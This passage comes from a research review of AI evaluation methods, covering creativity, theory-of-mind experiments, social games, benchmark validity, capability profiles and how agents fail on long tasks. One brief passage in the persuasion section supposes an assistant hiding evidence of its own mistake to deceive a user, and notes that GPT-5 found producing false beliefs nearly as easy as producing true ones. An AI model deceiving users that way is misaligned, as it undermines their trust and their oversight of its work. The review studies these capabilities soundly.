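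Researchers also disagree about what makes a proof good. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a proof becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not just theorems. On this view, a correct 199-page proof that nobody has understood has only partly served its purpose. That is a reasonable standard for mathematics as a profession, but a proof doesn't become more inventive when more people read it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find new uses for the ideas once they understand them.

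These results show that AI systems can produce original work on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, which a test that asks for uses for a brick could not show. They are a poor guide to creativity in fields where nobody can check the answer. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that works, but there is no such check for a novel. Beaty and colleagues also found that their creativity score correlated less strongly with scores on mathematics tests (0.53 with one index) than with scores on coding tests (0.78).

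### Whether creativity is separate and measurable

Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of their framework partly because it is hard to score and to separate from intelligence. The difficulty of scoring varies a great deal by task. A computer can check a proof, for example. The AI judges in AGC-Bench agreed closely on creative writing when they had a detailed list of criteria, with correlations of up to 0.88. For "shower thoughts", short amusing observations about everyday life, correlations were as low as 0.30. Such low agreement is a reason to distrust scores for jokes, but not to give up on measuring creativity. Even judges that agree can share a bias, so testers still need ratings from people.

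Separating creativity from intelligence is harder, and a creativity score's correlation of 0.77 with a general index suggests that today's benchmarks only partly separate the two. Beaty and colleagues have some evidence that their score measures something extra. It helped predict how closely a model's ratings of 1,862 creative answers matched people's, even after they controlled for reasoning and knowledge. However, this evidence concerns recognising creative work, which isn't the same as producing it.

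The studies of similarity make a better case for testing creativity separately. Between 2023 and 2026, models got much better at reasoning, coding and mathematics, while their answers to open-ended prompts became more alike. A general intelligence score would have shown only the improvement. Testers could show both trends by reporting the quality of a model's ideas separately from how often other models, and other users of the same model, produce the same ideas.

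## Experiments on social intelligence

Most experiments on social intelligence in AI systems test theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. Many use variants of a story that psychologists wrote to test children.

### The story of Sally and Anne

Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

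The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A child who ignores what Sally knows will say the box, where the marble really is. Children begin to answer correctly at about age four. Psychologists call this a *false-belief test*. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If she had stayed and watched, the right answer would be the box, and a child could give it without thinking about Sally.

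In a harder version, the child has to say where Anne thinks Sally will look, which involves a belief about a belief. Another version uses a misleading label instead of moving an object. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn with "chocolate" written on it, and the child, who knows what is inside, has to say what Sam thinks it contains.

### The dispute over early language models

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models newly written stories of both kinds. In the paper's first version, from February 2023, GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language, because so much text describes people with different beliefs.

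Later that month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that GPT-3.5 got the stories wrong after small changes to them. After each of the changes below, Sam has no good reason to believe the label.

| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 completed Sam's belief with "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
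| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would think the cat was in the basket. But it gave the same answer for Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program correctly answers a hundred multiplication problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

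Kosinski responded to critics by making the test stricter. Each of the 40 tasks in the revised version has a false-belief story and three controls in which the character ends up with a true belief, for example because she looks inside the bag. Each task also includes versions of all four stories with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solves a task only if it correctly completes two sentences about each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

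This scoring rule makes the gap between the two models look larger. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the sentences right would solve 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶), and one that got 98% right would solve 72%.

The controls rule out simple tricks such as always repeating the label. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that researchers should also rule out other explanations, such as learned associations between words. Researchers who study animals have done this for decades by combining evidence from many different experiments.

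### A wider range of tests

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people on five kinds of test: false beliefs, irony, hints (such as saying "It's a bit hot in here" next to a closed window), stories in which people say things they don't literally mean, and faux pas. Both models and people made almost no mistakes on the standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and non-literal remarks, but worse on faux pas.

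In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa says that they are horrible and that she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every such question right. It could make the inference but had been too cautious to state it.

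Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored higher than people on the faux pas test. The correct answer to that test's last question is always that the speaker didn't know, and follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 tended to give this answer regardless of the story. The original test had therefore overrated Llama 2, and it had also underrated another model.

Strachan and colleagues also gave altered false-belief stories like Ullman's to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. This weakens the argument that anyone with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial. Some of the changes also require knowledge of the physical world, such as that glass is transparent, so a wrong answer may not show a failure to reason about beliefs.

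### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models make almost no mistakes on the original stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason before they answer. All four got full marks on the Sally and Anne stories, and only Grok made a mistake on the version with a belief about a belief.

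The researchers also wrote 14 new stories, two for each of seven of Ullman's changes, because his originals might be in the training data. Full marks required both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The table separates the four stories in which a character returns to a room where the moved object is in plain sight, either in a transparent container or on top of something.

| Model | Ten other altered stories | Four stories with the object in plain sight |
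|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude with reasoning switched off | 70% | 0% |

In one of these four stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves the flower. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although he would see the flower as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to notice that. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) had reported something similar in older models, which often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents.

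Both explanations attribute this failure more to poor common sense about objects than to a poor understanding of minds. The reasoning models did well on stories about a transparent container with a false label, so transparency alone can't be the problem. Ullman's story about the transparent bag states that you can see what is inside, whereas his story about the glass chest leaves the reader to work it out, which may explain the difference. But there are only two stories for each change, and the new stories have no human baseline.

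Smaller models are still well behind people. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. For sentences such as "John thinks the book is in the…", they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible locations as the last word. People were right 82.7% of the time, the best models 74.5%, and the average model 56.4%. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with a tenfold increase in parameters.

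People got nearly everything right in the study by Strachan and colleagues but only 82.7% here, so the human baseline also depends on how researchers present the story. A model that can give the textbook answer may therefore still be wrong about what people will say. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers about a story with four containers instead of two. It predicted that 80–85% would choose the original container, but only 59–71% did. Its reasoning often cited studies in which 80–90% of people chose correctly, though those studies typically used two containers.

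### What a correct answer shows

Researchers can look inside open models to see how they arrive at an answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model. They found a group of components in its middle layers that registered when a character's belief differed from the current state of the world.

The same components responded in a task about photographs, where no one has a false belief. If someone photographs the marble in the basket and Anne then moves it to the box, the photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief. The components even responded in tasks without natural language. The model seems to solve false-belief stories at least partly with a general method for keeping outdated information separate from current facts, though it may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

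This affects what else the score can predict, though it doesn't make the model's answers any less correct. Keeping track of an outdated photograph has little to do with comforting a colleague or noticing that a customer is embarrassed, so a model could be excellent at the first and poor at the others.

Some newer question sets are broader. For example, *CogToM* (2026) has six tasks on beliefs and seven on non-literal language. But in most such tests the model still reads a story about other people and answers questions, without taking part in the events.

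### Answering questions and acting on the answers

A person may know what a friend believes and still say the wrong thing. To separate understanding from action, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally and Anne story in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave the model a belief, and it had to arrange events so that a character would come to hold it.

Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is actually in the lobby. The model can put the machine in the kitchen, send Olivia in to see it, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby while she is elsewhere. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals that must all be met at the end. The 600 tasks take place in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception.

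Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that already achieved the goal and had to answer every question about it correctly. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
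| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini was the best at answering questions and the worst of these four at acting. GPT-5 was the reverse, and in 74 tasks it brought about the right beliefs despite getting a matching question wrong. A developer who chose a model by its score on the questions would have picked the wrong one for acting. All these models have since been replaced, but test makers still can't assume that a model that answers questions well will also act well.

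GPT-5 was the only model to do better than people, who came second, ahead of Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough because the 40 participants had first passed two simple practice tasks, and they dragged objects and characters around a screen while the models gave commands in text. A change of setting, such as from a hotel to a military base, shouldn't matter to someone who understands the task. People's results varied less across the five settings, with a standard deviation in the success rate on false-belief tasks of about two percentage points, compared with four for GPT-5.

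The same skill can be used to inform people or to deceive them. An assistant might show a user new flight data so that she realises her friend will be late, or it might hide evidence of its own mistake. People and models both found it easier to produce true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider encouraging. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other leading models.

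### Games against an opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two competitive games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Each player in such a game has to predict an opponent who is doing the same, whereas a character who goes wherever the model sends her doesn't try to work out what the model is planning.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking when there is no inspection and by working when there is one. An employee who always shirks will soon be inspected every round. A better player thinks, "I've shirked three times, so the employer now expects it and will inspect. This time I'll work." The players can't talk, but the game rewards them for hiding their intentions, as they would when bluffing.

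The employer was a program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. The researchers tested some of the models twice, and the second time told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Player | Average payoff (0 to 1) | How often the player changed its choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 4% |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict first | 0.556 | 70% |
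| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, told to predict first | 0.502 | 39% |

Without the extra instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as people. As with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a tester who tried only one setup could have concluded that the model lacked an ability it had.

A higher payoff doesn't prove that a player understands its opponent. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict first, its payoff rose by more than half, yet its predictions were worse than chance. Players that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being less predictable. Sohail and colleagues therefore also compared each player's sequence of choices with mathematical models of different strategies. The choices of people, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the instruction best fitted a strategy that accounts for how the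 opponent will react.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three increasingly sophisticated programs. GPT-5 outscored 172 people against all three. It also did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But people had three seconds to choose and the models received a written history of earlier rounds, so part of GPT-5's lead may come from memory.

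### Persuasion, negotiation and word games

Other tests let models use language to influence or help another player, which is closer to most social life. Slater and colleagues describe a test by Moore and colleagues in which a model tries to persuade someone by choosing which facts to present in a chat. They also cite NegotiationToM, a question-and-answer test about what people believe during a negotiation. A model can do well on NegotiationToM without making an offer, so the test has the same weakness as the stories about Sally.

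Momentè and colleagues compared eight open models on dialogue games and on standard question sets. One of the games was Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words so that a partner can guess it. Models with higher scores for theory of mind and emotional intelligence tended to do better at the games, but those scores were less closely linked to results on the question sets. Only the result for emotional intelligence was statistically significant, and eight models are too few to be conclusive. Still, the findings are some evidence that the usual question sets miss social abilities that matter in conversation.

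### A customer who also has to act

Companies report one interactive test with a social side, τ²-bench, one of the few exceptions Mineault and colleagues found in their audit of the companies' release documents. The model plays a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Barres and Dong (2025) designed the telephone tasks so that the agent can't solve them alone.

Suppose a customer has no mobile data. The agent can look up the account and see that the contract is in order, but only the customer can check the phone's settings or restart it. The agent has to find out what the customer sees, explain what to do, and use the customer's answers to choose the next step. In older tests of this kind, the customer only supplied information, and the agent did everything else.

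Barres and Dong also ran a version without a customer, in which the agent controlled everything itself. Scores were significantly lower when the agent had to work through the customer, although the underlying problem was the same. This comparison isolates the social part of the task. A model that does well alone but badly with a customer can fix the phone but has trouble guiding someone else through the repair.

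According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes the airline and shop tasks if it gives the customer the necessary information and leaves the database in the correct state. An agent could therefore be rude or condescending throughout and still get full marks.

The customer is also simulated. The phone and its settings limit what the simulated customer can do, which makes its behaviour realistic in one respect and the test repeatable. But real customers misread the screen, press the wrong button, or say they have restarted the phone when they haven't. An agent that guides the simulated customer well may not notice when a real one is confused or losing patience.

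### Emotional understanding and disputed answers

People often disagree about the answers to tests of emotional understanding, a problem that the story of Sally and Anne mostly avoids. Ying and colleagues had 117 people respond to samples from nine existing benchmarks, including tests of social situations, irony, dark humour and theory of mind. On average, people's responses matched the official answers only 69.7% of the time.

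| Benchmark | How often people agreed with the official answer |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Recognising irony | 73% |
| Recognising dark humour | 73% |
| Typical social situations | 68% |
| Recognising supportive language | 45% |

The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. One item was the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its official label is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means definitely supportive. A model that scored 95% on this benchmark would be rather bad at predicting how most people would take a remark, even though it reproduced the benchmark makers' labels very well.

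Ying and colleagues want benchmarks of social intelligence to use people's actual responses as the standard, including how much they vary. If 60% of people find a joke funny and 40% find it cruel, a model should get credit for recognising the split. A model that can do this would also be more useful, since someone planning to tell the joke at a wedding needs to know that some guests may find it cruel.

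The faux pas stories show a related difficulty. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt and explained why, but it failed because of a question about what Lisa knew. A single score for "social understanding" would have hidden the difference between these abilities. Recognising hurt feelings in a story is also easier than noticing them in a conversation, where nobody has written down the relevant facts and the model itself may have caused the offence.

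### Programs in place of people

Tests of social intelligence are no longer scarce, and a great many of them measure theory of mind. The better theory of mind tests include controls, altered stories and human baselines. Fewer tests are interactive, and in those with the clearest designs, a program plays the other person.

| Test | Who plays the other party | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing about beliefs | Characters who do whatever the model directs | One short task |
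| Inspection game | A program that adapts to the player | 150 rounds |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Three programs with fixed levels of reasoning | 40 rounds each |
| τ²-bench | A simulated customer | One service request |

Programs are useful as opponents because every model faces the same one and the tester knows exactly how it reasons. Sohail and colleagues could check whether a player had correctly judged the opponent's level of sophistication only because they had set it themselves. They told human participants that the opponent was a real person, to encourage them to treat the program as one.

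Success against a program may not carry over to people. A program's strategy follows a regular pattern, so a model that is good at finding patterns can beat it without understanding human motives. People get bored, hold grudges, change their minds and sometimes refuse to cooperate. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that their obedient characters make the results less predictive of real situations, where someone may decline to leave the room.

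Much of social intelligence consists of learning about a particular person, such as whether a colleague prefers blunt criticism, and of earning trust or repairing it after a mistake. A test built around a single service request is too short to measure any of this. The most important gap is probably the shortage of tests with real people over weeks or months.

A test of social intelligence could build on existing methods for testing retention. For example, a model could tutor the same pupils in fractions for a school term and keep notes on each of them, while a second copy taught a similar group but lost its notes after every lesson. Testers would compare how quickly each copy found pupils' misunderstandings, how much the pupils learned, and how many wanted to continue. Human tutors would provide the baseline. The groups would have to be large because pupils differ far more than copies of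 a simulated customer.

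## Whether tested abilities predict performance on other tasks and at work

If all abilities rose together, a model's mathematics score would be a fair guide to its attention or tact, and the lack of tests for those would matter little. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing the scores of many models. They have also tried to predict how a model will do on new questions and which kinds of work suit it.

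### How many abilities explain the scores

The usual method is factor analysis. Suppose five models take six tests, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Algebra | Logic | Negotiation | Tact | Spelling | Recall after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 50 | 52 | 99 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 82 | 60 | 58 | 99 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 99 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 62 | 80 | 78 | 99 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 99 | 0 |

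Models that are good at algebra are also good at logic, with a correlation of 0.99. Negotiation and tact are just as strongly correlated, but the correlation between algebra and negotiation is zero. Each model's technical score (the average of algebra and logic) and social score (the average of negotiation and tact) therefore summarise the first four columns, reproducing all 20 results to within one point.

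Factor analysis would find these two hidden variables, each accounting for about half of the variation in the four tests. Someone who gave only the algebra and logic tests would find one factor and might conclude that models have a single general ability.

The last two columns never become factors, because all the models spell equally well and all score zero on memory. Factor analysis misses abilities that all the models share, as it does with people, and abilities that they all lack. But the memory column is the most important one in the table for a company that wants an assistant to remember its customers.

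Studies of real models have found different numbers of factors. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, compares three of these studies in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026). In 2023, David Ilić found one general factor. That year Ryan Burnell, later the first author of Google DeepMind's framework, and his colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used principal component analysis, a closely related technique, and found two, which he called "general capability" and "claudiness" in his article's title, the latter evidently after Anthropic's Claude models.

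The team blames the disagreement on the choice of models and benchmarks. Burnham, for example, used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The set of models also changes every few months, so a factor that separates this year's models can vanish next year if all the new ones have the ability. Psychologists have less trouble with this, since the human population changes slowly. Adding models or benchmarks can also shift the scale of Epoch AI's index of general capability, which compares models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

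A strong general factor is still a common result, and Beaty and colleagues found one in creativity scores too. Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, i.e. brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another, although the ADeLe Team argues that it is inconsistent to believe both. Factors describe differences between models, whereas jaggedness describes differences within one. If every model scored exactly 60 points lower on retention than on mathematics, one factor would explain all the variation between models, and every model would still be jagged.

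In that case a buyer could tell from mathematics scores alone which model retains the most, but not whether any model retains enough for the job. Researchers could discover the 60-point gap only by testing retention. So a general factor among existing tests is weak evidence about abilities that those tests leave out.

### Rating what each question requires

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) chose the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each test question on 18 demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven are general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A nineteenth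 number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated samples of 50 questions for each demand and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The researchers wanted level 4 to mean the same thing on every scale, so as a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below. Roughly one person in a thousand should be able to answer a question at level 4. This calibration is shaky, because the paper suggests that the story of Sally and Anne may be at level 4 for understanding other minds, but most people can solve it from early childhood.

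Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, have started to recalibrate the scales using real results from school and reasoning tests. Because the test takers don't represent humanity, the researchers used language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do. On the adjusted scales, current AI was stronger relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

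To estimate a model's ability in natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level than natural science. The estimate is the level of demand at which the model answers half of these questions correctly. One large Llama model had an estimate of 4.3 and answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. Copying each of the hardest 699 questions into the test 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave the estimate at 4.3, because the model would still answer the same share correctly at each level.

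The method also helps with the long argument about whether language models can reason, by showing how difficult a problem can be before a model's reasoning fails. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both tests are intended to measure mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning, while the hard olympiad problems require about 4 or 5. The model's level was 4.5.

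Abilities did not all improve together across the 15 models tested. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and all are now old. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason before answering improved their logic, quantitative reasoning, ability to pick out relevant information and, less predictably, understanding of other minds. Even a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. A buyer who judged these models by a knowledge test would have missed much of what the reasoning models were good at.

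All 15 models tended to succeed on questions that required little attention and fail on those that required a lot, and they differed little from each other in this respect. A factor analysis of these models might therefore find no attention factor, even though how much attention a question requires is a good predictor of whether they will get it wrong.

### What 14 benchmarks turned out to measure

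Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions required that ability at an average level of at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1, and required every other ability at an average level below 2.

Six of the 20 benchmarks didn't measure any ability by this standard. For each of the other 14, the ADeLe Team listed every ability that the makers claimed or the ratings detected, and calculated what share were both claimed and detected. The highest share was 40%, for a science test called SciBench, and nine of the 14 had a share of 0%. For example, the ratings classed a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning as a test of applied and social science.

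The benchmarks are probably better than these percentages suggest. A test in which every question required level 3 logic would fail the standard because its questions didn't vary, even though nobody could pass it without logic. The researchers also had to translate the makers' claims into their own 18 terms. MedCalcBench got 0% because its questions measured attention and scanning, which was not on the translated list. But its makers say it tests whether a model can extract a patient's details from a text, which is surely a kind of scanning. The broader finding, that benchmarks mix in abilities their makers don't mention, is more reliable than any single percentage.

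The collection barely tested social understanding. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) noted in an earlier version that most of the benchmarks made no demand on it. In the ADeLe Team's published counts, only 343 questions, about 2% of the total, demanded social understanding at least as much as anything else, compared with 3,286 for logical reasoning. The 15 social profiles therefore come from a rather small set of questions.

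ADeLe has no scale for retention or cognitive growth. Its "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" scale covers forming a concept within one question, not remembering it the following week. Better ratings can show which abilities existing questions require, but testing abilities that none of them require would take new questions.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

If the 18 demands are meaningful, they should help predict results on questions a model hasn't attempted. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They scored these programs on pairs of right and wrong answers, like those used to test models' confidence, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

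The program succeeded in about 84% of pairs when it had trained on questions from the same tasks, 81% on new tasks, and 75% on new benchmarks. The main competitor was a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question. It did equally well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, at 79%, but its accuracy fell much more on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the simple program took four seconds on a laptop chip.

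This is good evidence that the ratings carry over to new material, but an important part of the predictions comes from how long, unusual or easy to guess a question is, rather than from abilities. The new material was also fairly similar to the old. Zhou and colleagues had left out tasks with very long answers or more than one valid answer, and then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders disagreed or were unsure about the result. Those criteria would exclude most work. If accuracy falls from 84% to 75% between one set of exam questions and another, it will probably fall further between an exam and a job.

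### Matching AI systems to jobs

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a Cambridge-led team supported by the consulting firm Accenture tried to extend the method to the workplace. They point out that business leaders often name reliability as a major barrier to using AI, and that a manager can't tell from a benchmark score of 85% which tasks a system will fail.

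GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated about 19,500 questions on 18 abilities. The team dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings did not agree. The correlation between the ratings was 0.09 for attention combined with inhibitory control and −0.03 for prospective memory, which means remembering to do what you had planned.

Attention disappeared from the profiles before anyone had scored a system on it. Zhou and colleagues had kept attention, but they defined it as locating things in a stream of information, which a rater can judge from the text of a question. The workplace team defined it as controlling one's thoughts and behaviour to stay on the task. It is hard to judge how much of that control a written question requires when nothing in it distracts the reader.

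The raters agreed more closely on the other 16 abilities, but hard questions tended to require many of them at once, so the team merged the 16 into eight groups. One group combines metacognition with working memory, cognitive flexibility and pattern recognition, so metacognition has no score of its own either.

The team then estimated profiles for three Gemini and three OpenAI models, most of them small and all since replaced by newer models. The table gives averages across the six, on a logarithmic scale with no fixed maximum.

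| Ability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Reasoning about causes and uses | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Knowing that unseen objects still exist | 0.29 | 45.8% |

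All six systems had similar profiles, strong on facts and language and weak on planning and objects. The better systems stood out in planning and control rather than knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, and the next best system scored 2.37. A general factor can mislead here because the systems differ in overall level but share the same weaknesses.

However, the profiles depend heavily on the statistical model used to estimate them. Accuracy was 59.0% on questions that require factual memory and 57.3% on those that require planning, yet the estimated ability levels are 5.59 and 1.99. Nearly every question requires some of both, so the two accuracy figures come from almost the same questions, and the estimated levels depend on how the model attributes each failure to an ability. The estimates for the three lowest abilities were the hardest to separate from the others. In simulations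 with invented systems, the method recovered the shape of the true profiles well, but the simulations used the same assumptions as the analysis.

The high score for social cognition also needs a caveat because about a third of the questions came from tests of theory of mind, emotions and social norms, in which a model answers questions about a situation. Slater and colleagues found that models could be good at answering such questions but bad at acting on the answers.

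### What employees said they need

For the other half of the study, the team surveyed 539 people and kept the responses of the 410 who passed its quality checks. Their jobs ranged from warehouse work to programming and client care. Each person chose the five activities most important to their role. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

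Planning, working memory, language, memory for facts and memory for skills got the most points for nearly every activity. Jobs differed mainly in the abilities that got fewer points. For example, people in hospitality, sales and client care gave more weight to theory of mind and empathy. The two abilities that the team later dropped had together received about 7 of every 100 points. That is less than the 11 they would get if all 18 abilities had equal shares, but still a noticeable part of what employees thought a helper needs.

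Employees seldom chose metacognition, although Tolan and colleagues had found that most jobs use it. The workplace team suspects that people overlook abilities they use automatically. Someone who rereads an email before sending it may think of this as writing rather than monitoring their own performance. Because employees had only five choices per activity, they could easily leave such abilities out.

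To match systems to activities, the team averaged each system's levels using the employees' points as weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little. This follows almost automatically from the inputs, because employees gave similar weights for nearly every activity and one system was far ahead in planning. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a single general score is enough for choosing a system. The order changed somewhat for socially demanding activities. For building rapport, GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, rose to the top of the middle group.

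*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* presents these scores as a way to choose candidates for a trial, and readers shouldn't rely on them for more than that. The employees rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the work requires, so the scores aren't probabilities of success. The team has not compared them with results from deployments. It also tested models on their own, whereas a company would usually deploy an agent whose harness supplies tools and notes. For instance, a program that keeps track of stock in a warehouse could make up for a model's failure to keep track of objects it can't see.

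### Why agents fail at long tasks

Tasks at work also tend to take longer than those in most tests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, ranks tasks by how long they take people and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Many of the tasks are in programming. According to Mineault and colleagues, that length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they ask whether the way agents fail has also changed.

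They compare two lengths for each model: the one at which it succeeds 80% of the time and the one at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

success = e^(−λ*t*)

where λ is the risk. Success is 80% when λ*t* is 0.223 and 50% when λ*t* is 0.693, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.223 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.32. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit this well, with ratios of about 0.3. From GPT-4 to Mythos the ratio has been about 0.2. For people it is 0.04.

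A lower ratio means the risk falls as the task goes on. Three hypothetical workers who each complete half of all ten-hour tasks illustrate the effect. The last column assumes that risk changes smoothly, following a standard formula called a Weibull curve.

| Worker | Ratio | Length at which 80% succeed | Success on 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.32 | 3.2 hours | 0.1% |
| Like recent models | 0.2 | 2 hours | 3% |
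| Like people | 0.04 | 24 minutes | 21% |

The human-like worker is less dependable than the other two on short tasks but far more likely to finish a very long one. Someone who has completed the first ten hours probably understands the job and can deal with later problems.

Mineault and colleagues attribute people's low ratio largely to metacognition, which helps them recover from mistakes. They suggest that models gained part of this ability from the more extensive training that developers gave them after their initial training, starting with GPT-4. The models' ratio has barely changed since then, which fits the researchers' view that agents have improved mainly by making fewer mistakes.

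The ratios could have other causes. The human figure combines many people, and a mixed group can produce a low ratio even if nobody in it corrects a mistake. Suppose half the group are novices, who each have a 37% chance of staying on track through any given hour, and half are experts, who each have a 99% chance. Each person's risk of failure is constant, but the group completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of 3.4-hour tasks. That gives a ratio of 0.15, lower than that of any recent model. The group's risk seems to fall over time because most of the novices fail early, leaving mainly experts.

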